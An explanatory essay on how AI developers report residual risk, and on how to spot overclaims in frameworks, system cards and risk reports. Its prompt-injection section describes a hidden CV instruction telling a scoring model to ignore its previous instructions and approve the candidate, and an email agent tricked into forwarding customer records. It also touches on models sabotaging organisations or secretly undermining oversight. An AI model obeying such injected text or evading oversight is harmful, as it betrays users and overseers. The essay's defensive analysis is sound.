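# Overclaiming residual risk in AI safety documentation and how to detect it

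## Residual risk and the documents that report it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. Companies that build large AI models now publish documents that describe how dangerous those models are, what safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. Governments, customers and researchers rely on these documents because few of them can test the models or inspect the safeguards themselves.

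A developer can truthfully write "we have addressed this risk" whether it has removed the risk or still depends on people to control it. Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, could delete a company's customer records. One developer gives the agent no access to the database, so it cannot delete the records, and nobody has to do any work to keep it that way. Another gives it full access and has an employee approve each deletion, so the records are safe only while the employee is at the desk, reads each request and understands it.

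Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards. A mitigation is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, whether it removes the danger, reduces it or leaves it to someone else. A safeguard is a mitigation built into or around a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Risk acceptance is the decision to go ahead with a known residual risk. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses the inherent risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether it can accept that risk.

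### Probability, size and the fraction left over

Risk usually has two parts. The US Department of Energy's *Risk*, a page of official definitions, describes it as the combined effect of the probability and the consequences of a failure. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report adds a third part for the work that mitigations do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the passage, which amounts to this:

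residual risk = p × h × u

Here p is the probability that the dangerous event occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. The product of p and h is the inherent risk.

An invented case shows how much residual risk depends on u. A company sells access to a chatbot that could help a criminal defraud a bank. The company estimates a 10% chance of a serious attempt in the coming year and a $50 million loss if nothing stops it. The inherent risk is 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million a year. If the safeguards leave 1% of the harm unmitigated, the residual risk is $50,000 a year. If they leave 20%, it is $1 million a year, twenty times as much.

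The fraction can move that far without any safeguard getting worse. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attempts that pass through it. It lets 1% of all attempts through if it runs on all the company's traffic, but about 20% if it runs on only 81% of the traffic and attempts are spread evenly. More will get through if criminals learn where the filter is off. Tests can also understate u, because they usually count attempts and u is a fraction of the harm. A filter might block 99 clumsy attempts out of 100 and miss the skilled one that would have caused most of the loss.

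Anthropic uses the formula for misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. In its report, the company splits the risk into known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that would appear across a wide range of inputs, and unknown severe misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. It then discusses the factors for each in words. For instance, it describes catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", which could mean a u of 1% or 20%.

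Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs. He also disputes Anthropic's rating of harm from unknown, widespread misalignment as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If such misalignment exists, he argues, it has escaped detection, so nobody is likely to have mitigated it. How much this matters depends on p. Anthropic considers that kind of misalignment very unlikely, and if it is right, even a large u adds little to the total.

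But a single wrong assumption can raise both p and u. Much of the argument assumes that the models have little ability to undermine oversight secretly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that were false. Hidden misalignment would then be harder to rule out and harder to stop.

### Four kinds of document

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Company staff write it before the models it will cover and revise it as they learn. Its readers are the public, regulators and the company's employees. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires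 large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

A framework is written before the model, so it addresses residual risk by setting a rule. Google's April 2026 framework is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A model that reaches none of them "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because Google reasons that it lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to a severe harm. For such a model, the rule makes u irrelevant, and the judgment depends entirely on tests of what the model can do. For models above a threshold, Google requires an assessment of the residual risk and, at the higher levels, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

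A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, to tell customers, researchers and others how the model did in safety tests and what safeguards it has. The card's statements about residual risk tend to concern one model and often one safeguard. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports tests of the models' hacking abilities and attempts by internal and external testers to get past the safeguards against misuse. It concludes that breaking those safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is a claim about u for one kind of misuse. To estimate the residual risk, a reader also needs to know how many people will try to break the safeguards and what they could do if they succeeded.

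A risk report is a periodic document that assesses the risk from all of a developer's models and safeguards together. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months. The company's specialists draft it, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it before it goes to the board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under this policy. It goes further than a system card by covering models that the company runs only internally and by assessing security controls and safeguards alongside the models' abilities. Its conclusions are ratings for whole categories of catastrophe. For example, it rates the risk that models would sabotage the organisations using them as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of novel chemical or biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

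In August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to the August report, as thezvi quotes it, the company's detailed claims would by themselves support "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The rating therefore reflects both the level of risk those claims support and the company's doubt about them.

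Ratings of this kind stay accurate only if people maintain the conditions they describe. In its policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the mitigations a risk report describes or to record noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. However, the company mostly assesses its own work. GovAI's analysis of the policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

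Security threat models, which come from software engineering, describe who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what defenses exist. A product's developers and maintainers write the threat model for people who install the product or look for vulnerabilities in it, and update it as the code changes. OpenClaw (2026), a platform for AI agents that connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, published one in February that gives most threats their own entry, with a line for current mitigations and another for residual risk. One entry covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and which could be used to change what the agent's tools do. The mitigation is to ask for the user's approval before running dangerous commands, and the residual risk is listed as "High - Relies on user judgment".

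This is blunter than most of what the large developers publish, and more useful, because it gives the reason with the rating. Readers can also see from the reason who has to keep preventing the harm. The current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, rates the effectiveness of a malware scan on downloadable extensions as "High when enabled". The scan needs a key from the operator, so quoting the rating without "when enabled" changes the claim.

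### What counts as an overclaim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes rules for a leading machine-learning conference and explicitly includes residual-risk claims in their scope. It defines a "frontier AI safety claim" as a published assertion about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about the mitigation of its risks to society, that is liable to inform public governance, standards or procurement. A model counts as highly capable if its training used more computation than a legal threshold, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Smaller models are covered when a paper reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

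The definition depends on a distinction between descriptive and normative claims. Reporting a model's benchmark score is descriptive, while claiming that the model is safe enough, or that its developer has adequately mitigated the danger, is normative. A number falls within the definition only when its authors use it to argue that a model is fit for release, has or has not crossed a threshold, or has adequate mitigations. Vishwarupe and colleagues contend that disclosure is backwards, because the most consequential claims are often the hardest for anyone else to reproduce.

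An overclaim is a statement about residual risk that is stronger than the evidence given for it. Overclaims are easy to make when moving from a descriptive result to a normative conclusion. If a safeguard stops all 100 attacks in a developer's test, the developer can fairly report that result. Claiming that the safeguard stops all attacks of this kind would be an overclaim, because a safeguard that fails against 2% of such attacks would still stop all 100 about 13% of the time (0.98^100). The remedy, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it.

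On this definition, an overclaim need not be a lie. Lying means asserting something you believe to be false, and outsiders can seldom establish from a published document what the developer believed. They can, however, compare each claim with the evidence offered for it. An overclaim may also turn out to be true, and some false statements are honest errors rather than overclaims. For example, a developer may check a safeguard carefully, report the result accurately, and still be wrong because of a fault that no reasonable check would have caught.

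Real cases are harder to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models. In February 2026, during that period, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among the protections on its stronger models. The company reported the gap itself, which suggests a mistake more than a deception. Whether the February statement was also an overclaim depends on what checks supported it. If nobody had confirmed that the filters were running on all the traffic, the statement gave readers who assumed full coverage more assurance than the evidence justified.

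Much of the public evidence on this subject comes from Anthropic because it has disclosed a great deal about its own errors. Outsiders have less to find when a developer publishes less, so finding fewer errors is not evidence that the developer behaves better.

A claim can also be true but badly supported. It is an overclaim if it is worded firmly, but not if the author admits that the support is weak, as when a developer writes that it suspects a risk is low but has little evidence. The February risk report rated as "very low" the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument for this rating, which relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a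 "no". The argument also did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed with the rating because its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it. The rating was therefore an overclaim when Anthropic published it, although it was correct as far as METR could tell. Reviewing Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) again accepted the overall conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was confident partly because the model had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that no developer can have on the day of release.

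## Removing a risk, reducing it, or leaving it to someone else

ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out three steps for making machines safer, which designers follow in order. The designer first tries to make the machine itself safe, for instance by narrowing the gap between two moving parts until no finger fits. If that leaves too much danger, the designer adds safeguards, such as a guard that stops the machine when somebody opens it. The designer then describes any remaining danger in the warnings and the instruction handbook.

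ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), an earlier edition, gives the reason for this order. Measures built into the machine "are likely to remain effective", but even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, repeats this explanation almost word for word. That draft failed a vote in October 2025, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, and a third draft went out for consultation in August 2026.

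According to the 2025 draft, only the design step can eliminate a hazard. The draft also distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user has taken precautions too. A manufacturer can fit a guard to a saw and recommend goggles, but a risk estimate that includes the goggles' protection is right only if buyers wear them. An AI developer's estimate can likewise assume that customers will take precautions.

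Makers of medical devices follow a similar order under another standard, ISO 14971. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body BSI, gives examples of each step. A manufacturer can design a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice, or print a warning against reuse, which works only if everyone who handles the device heeds it.

Workplace safety uses a longer list, the hierarchy of controls: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, and personal protective equipment. OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace safety regulator, gives several ways to prevent falls. Doing the work at ground level eliminates the hazard. A guardrail, an engineering control, protects everyone near the edge, whether or not they are paying attention. Training (an administrative control)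 and a harness (personal protective equipment) depend on workers remembering the training and clipping on the harness. Substitution means using something less dangerous, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.

The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the CDC, the US public health agency, rates its top three levels as more effective because they work "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

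The lists differ on where to place measures that warn or equip people. BSI counts alarms and gloves as protective measures, the middle step in its order. OSHA classes alarms as administrative controls, and the CDC puts gloves at the bottom. An alarm does little unless someone responds to it, so a scale based on human effort has to split BSI's middle step in two.

### Four responses to a security risk

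Security specialists usually group responses to a risk into categories without ranking them. NIST, the US standards agency, lists four options for AI risks: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. Avoiding a risk means removing its cause, often by giving up a function or shutting down a system. Transferring it means shifting the responsibility or the loss to someone else, for example by contract. FedVTE, a US government training programme, teaches that accepting a risk should be a deliberate, documented decision.

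No option is always better than another, since a company may sensibly accept a trivial risk and avoid a grave one. But the options differ in how much work they leave for people. If a company removes a function, nobody has to guard it. If it adds controls, someone has to maintain them. If it transfers the risk, another party has to manage it, and if it accepts the risk, the danger remains.

Transferring a risk is easy to mistake for reducing it. Suppose the company in the earlier bank-fraud example has a residual risk of $1 million a year and buys insurance against the losses. Fraud is as likely as before and would cost as much, so the residual risk is still $1 million a year, but the insurer now bears it.

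The word "mitigation" has no fixed meaning. A security guideline from the Missouri Office of Administration uses "risk mitigation" for all four options, including accepting the risk and continuing to run the system. An organisation that followed this guideline could do nothing about a risk and still report, correctly by that definition, that it had mitigated the risk.

### The European legal version

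The EU's AI Act makes the engineers' order a legal duty for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 9*). Under Article 9(5), the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and sometimes training, to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

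The first of these duties covers both elimination and reduction, so a provider can comply with it without eliminating any risk. Under the article, some measures also depend on the deployer, and providers must consider what knowledge, experience and training they can expect a deployer to have.

The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. EU legislators postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were not ready. Most system cards describe general-purpose models, which come under a separate chapter of the Act. Article 9 therefore does not govern a statement about such a model itself, though it will apply to a high-risk system built with one.

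### One scale for AI documents

AI developers' published frameworks have no comparable order. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards. The frameworks tended to divide measures into safety and security, or deployment and security, and rarely explained how the company would carry out the measures.

The older orders can be combined into one scale with five grades: eliminated, reduced by design, reduced by an operator-dependent mitigation, transferred, and accepted. An operator-dependent mitigation works only while a person or organisation keeps doing something, such as approving, monitoring or patching. The scale draws on the standards but is not itself a standard. It ranks risks by how much they depend on people, not by how large they are, so a transferred risk may be trivial and a risk reduced by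 design may still be intolerable. Many risks need more than one grade, because a developer has to transfer or accept whatever it does not remove.

Calling a risk "eliminated" requires evidence that no route to the harm remains. For the AI agent that could delete a company's customer records, the developer would have to show that the agent has no permission to change the database and cannot reach the records another way, such as through a backup tool or an employee's saved password. A year without a deletion would not be enough. The 2025 ISO draft warns designers not to presume that a risk is low because there have been few or no accidents. The claim should also cover only deletion by this agent, since the company could still lose its records in other ways, such as a fire.

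A claim that a risk is "reduced by design" needs a measurement of the risk that remains. If the developer limits the agent to 20 deletions a day, it should state how much damage 20 deletions could do and show that neither the agent nor the user can raise the limit. The CDC similarly says that the best engineering controls are part of the original design, prevent users from interfering with them, and need little user action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers choose a measurable sign that each mitigation is working and set the level it must reach. Setting that level before testing prevents the developer from lowering it after seeing the result.

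When a mitigation depends on operators, developers need to measure both how well it works when people do their part and how often they do it. Suppose employees catch 90% of harmful deletions when they read the request, but read only 70% of requests. They catch 63% of harmful deletions overall (0.9 × 0.7), and 37% get through. A developer that reports only the 90% implies that 10% get through, less than a third of the real figure. Similarly, BSI says medical device manufacturers must verify both that they have implemented a measure and that it is effective.

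A developer that writes "transferred" should be able to name the party that now has the risk and show that this party knows about it and can act on it. A clause deep in a contract may settle who pays, but it does not show that the customer knows which setting to change. It also does not protect people outside the contract, such as the customer's own clients, whose records the agent deletes.

To label a risk "accepted", an organisation needs a record of who made the decision, how large they thought the risk was, and why they went ahead. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for evidence that a system's residual risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, which is hard to provide if the organisation has never stated a tolerance. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's advice by the US privacy group EPIC, NIST also advises organisations to mark which residual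 risks they have accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. Those labels are close to the lower grades of this scale.

### Testing for dependence on people

A reader can place a mitigation on the scale by asking who must do what, how often, and what happens if they stop. If the agent has no access to the database, nobody has to do anything to maintain the mitigation. Someone could grant it access later, but only deliberately, whereas a mitigation that depends on the operator can fail through neglect.

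Most mitigations depend on people to some degree. Even exhaust ventilation in a workshop, which OSHA classes as an engineering control, requires training, periodic inspections and preventive maintenance, according to the worksheet. If the maintenance stops, the fan may run for months before it fails, whereas a respirator stops protecting a worker as soon as they take it off.

AI filters are similar. One type, the classifier guard, is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Users do not have to do anything, but the developer has to run the guard on every route into the model, watch for outages and update it as attackers find new methods. If the developer leaves a route uncovered, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms, the guard does nothing there. So although the guard looks like a reduction by design, an accurate description would be "reduced by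 design for users, as long as we keep the filter running on all traffic".

How often people have to act also matters. A company that checks a setting every quarter has to remember four times a year. An employee who answers 50 approval requests on each of 250 working days makes 12,500 decisions a year, and one careless decision may be enough to cause the harm. People may also have a reason to skip the work. The 2025 ISO draft tells designers to consider whether a measure slows production or is awkward to use, because either gives users an incentive to defeat it.

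The effect of people no longer answering requests depends on the software's design. If the software holds each deletion request until an employee answers, the work waits and the records are safe when the employee goes home, but if it approves requests automatically after ten minutes, records get deleted. Neither design protects the records if the employee clicks "approve" without reading.

### Database injection and prompt injection

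Two attacks with similar names show the difference between eliminating a risk and reducing it. The older one, SQL injection, is named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. A website might build a command by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks, as in `find customers whose name is 'Smith'`. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It then searches for customers who are called x or for whom 1 equals 1, so it returns every customer.

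Programmers can remove this danger with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the text cannot change the command. If an attacker enters malicious text, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds nobody. No one has to recognise the attack or keep a list of suspicious phrases.

A developer can call the risk of SQL injection eliminated for that query. To call it eliminated for a whole website, the developer would have to show that every query handles visitors' text safely, because one unsafe query brings the risk back. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after SQL injection first appeared, and became rare only after years of breaches had led to better defaults. For much of that time, a site's owner could truthfully have said that a complete fix existed while running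 a site that did not use it.

Prompt injection so far has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argued that it may never have one. One example in the article is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

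A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can keep them separate. But a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These methods make attacks harder, but attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

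David C mainly recommends limiting what the system can do after an attack succeeds. When a model reads text from an outsider, it should have only the privileges that the developer would give that outsider. If the recruiter's model can only record a score, a hidden instruction cannot make it email the other applicants' CVs to a stranger. The developer has eliminated that consequence even though the model can still be fooled. The candidate may still get an undeserved interview, so the risk of a wrong score is at best reduced. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool, and choosing not to use one is what the security specialists call avoidance.

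### Rewriting "the risk is mitigated"

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers email and can look up customer records. An attacker could send it an email with hidden instructions to forward those records to a stranger. The company writes that "the risk is mitigated". Each sentence in the table describes a different situation in which the company might write this. The details are invented.

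| Grade | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Eliminated | "The agent that reads outside email has no access to customer records, directly or through other tools, so hidden instructions cannot make it forward them." |
| Reduced by design | "The agent can open at most 20 customer records a day, and users cannot raise the limit. A successful attack could expose 20 records a day out of 40,000." |
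| Reduced by an operator-dependent mitigation | "An employee must approve every email that contains customer records. In a trial, employees stopped 45 of 60 planted attacks. Nothing else stops an email that they approve by mistake." |
| Transferred | "We do not block this attack. Customers must restrict the agent's access to their records themselves, and the setup guide explains how." |
| Accepted | "The agent can be tricked into forwarding customer records. Our head of security accepted this risk in March because the records hold only published business addresses, and will review the decision in September." |

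The first sentence is the strongest claim and the easiest to disprove, since one working route to the records would refute it. The third sounds worse than "the risk is mitigated", but a customer can learn from it that a quarter of the planted attacks succeeded and that the result depends on the customer's own staff. A customer with busy staff might decide not to connect the agent to its records at all.

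### Whether the grades fit learned systems

One could object that a scale borrowed from machinery does not suit AI. An engineer can measure the gap between two rollers and know that a hand will not fit, but a language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can yet inspect it and prove that it will never produce a given output. If developers can eliminate almost no risks, the top grade will go unused and most safeguards will fall into the two grades below it. Campos and colleagues note that frontier AI has few mitigations for the most consequential risks, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing risk management standards were not written with frontier AI in mind.

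The objection is right about the model itself, but a model usually causes harm through something else, such as a database, a payment system or an email account. Developers control those connections with ordinary software and can often remove a route to harm entirely. Machinery standards have a milder form of the same limitation, since the 2025 ISO draft states that all products keep some residual risk. Even if no risk control qualified for the top grade, the grade would still be useful, because readers would know to distrust any document that uses the word "eliminated".

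The objection is strongest when the model's answer is the danger, as when a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more infectious. The developer cannot disconnect the chatbot from its answers. It can train the model to refuse, which reduces the risk by design, but the evidence will be a success rate in tests, not a proof. It can add filters, which it then has to keep running. Or it can avoid the risk by not building or releasing a model with that ability. Campos and colleagues argue that developers should halt development when their controls cannot reach the required level.

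## How safety frameworks decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, sets out a sequence of steps for deciding whether to accept a risk.

### From inherent risk to acceptance at Google

Google first chooses which dangers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. In each area it defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework also introduced lower "tracked capability levels" in two areas, for harm that is significant but not severe.

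The inherent risk assessment compares a model with these levels. Google tests each new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, and sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels because models may improve between assessments. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

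If a model reaches a level, Google applies security and deployment mitigations. Security mitigations make it harder to steal or alter the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment mitigations, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring accounts, make the model harder to misuse. Staff then assess the residual risk. They can consider how well the safeguards did in tests, how likely somebody is to get around them or turn them off, how many people will have access, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. For a critical level, they also write a safety case. Finally, an "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

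A few clauses largely determine that decision. A model below every level passes without any assessment of residual risk. A model that has reached a misuse level can pass partly because of other companies' models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

A model can pass the security clause without the protection that Google recommends. For its misuse levels, Google recommends "security level 2+", a baseline from the research organisation RAND with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A model can also pass if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches that of comparable models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google warns in the same document that publishing weights may let people remove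 a model's built-in safeguards, so passing a model on that last ground could mean accepting a risk that Google has done little to reduce.

### What the verdicts mean

Google does not give a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk, and its explanations of the term are circular. It considers deployment mitigations adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", and it defines a safety case as an argument that severe risks are at an acceptable level. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and says that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

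Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can release a model with dangerous abilities only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify how unlikely that harm must become. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the model's abilities, the threat model, the evidence for the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's top leadership decides. In terms of the formula p × h × u, the framework sets a minimum for h but leaves the tolerable values of p and u open.

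In September 2026 OpenAI applied this test to GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for this level. It required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the level. In August the company was still rewriting the document, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

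OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has other safeguards for requests it does not refuse. But when OpenAI announced the decision, it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so readers could not tell whether Astra had passed easily or narrowly.

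Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, instead requires each risk report to assess the risk that remains from every threat after mitigations, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no ceiling on this remaining risk, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify a large risk. It also has no scale for the words used to rate risk in the reports. Anthropic writes that the industry should keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but doesn't specify how low that is.

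Without a scale, people can use the same word for very different levels of risk. Suppose two executives both call the yearly risk of a $200 billion catastrophe "very low", but one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is $2 billion a year by the first estimate and $2 million by the second. Both executives could sign the same risk report without discovering that their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

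### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher gave every company a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and two others checked the scores for consistency. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. The four areas in the table counted equally towards the total.

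| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest total score and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues attribute these low scores to thresholds that rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

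The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational and which three of them, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, helped write. Even so, the bottom row of the table shows that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best clause its competitors had already published on each criterion.

The study grades documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or set a threshold too high to catch anything dangerous. The authors disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The scores predate version 3.1 of Google's framework and version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so they are a poor guide to the current wording of either.

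The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, makes a more basic criticism that existing frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. Clearer wording would not fix this, because a precise rule about what to do at the threshold offers little protection if a company cannot tell how close a model is to being dangerous. Google's alert thresholds allow for some error, as does OpenAI's practice of treating a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But the companies still have to guess how much to allow.

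### Whether numerical limits would help

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research on AI risk, found that frameworks rarely use numerical risk thresholds. Developers are concerned that such numbers would imply false precision. Anthropic's original testing rules included a sixfold safety buffer below its capability thresholds. In 2024 the company replaced the figure with informal estimates because it considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal to build towards. It says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI ability adds its own complexity.

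This argument has considerable merit. There has been no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.1% would look like a measurement but depend on judgment as much as the word "low" does. Staff working under a hard limit could also be tempted to adjust uncertain assumptions until the total fell just below it.

But these are mainly reasons to distrust precise estimates, and a company can state a limit without a precise estimate because a limit is a choice about how much risk to take. A developer could declare that it will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing thousands of people, and admit that its estimates for a new model range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Readers would then know that the evidence did not yet show that the model met the developer's own limit. Stelling and colleagues also give credit for limits stated in words,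 such as a scenario that the company will not allow.

Developers also use numbers to define abilities. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. One of OpenAI's tests for self-improvement is whether a model could produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both figures are hard to measure, but the companies evidently preferred a rough number to none.

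### Verdicts that improve while the danger does not

Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes any weakening of standards visible. Without one, a developer can reach a more favorable conclusion about the same danger by comparing itself with riskier competitors, rewriting a threshold or narrowing what the conclusion covers. These changes don't make the model safer, though there may be good reasons for them.

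Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds beyond what other available models already pose. Suppose five companies sell chatbots that would all give criminals the same help, and this help creates a 10% chance of a serious attack each year. A sixth company that releases a similar chatbot can report a marginal risk close to zero, because criminals gain almost nothing from it. Each of the other five could report the same for its own chatbot, and the public would still face a 10% chance of an attack.

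Marginal risk is a sensible measure for some decisions. If the sixth company held back, it would disappoint its customers and protect almost nobody. But a low marginal risk does not make the 10% tolerable. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could also lead companies to weaken their standards together, because each company's poor safeguards give the others a reason to relax theirs.

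OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions, and OpenAI does not say whether these conditions apply there. Google's framework does not require Google to tell the public when a comparison with competitors has affected a decision.

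Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, in February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

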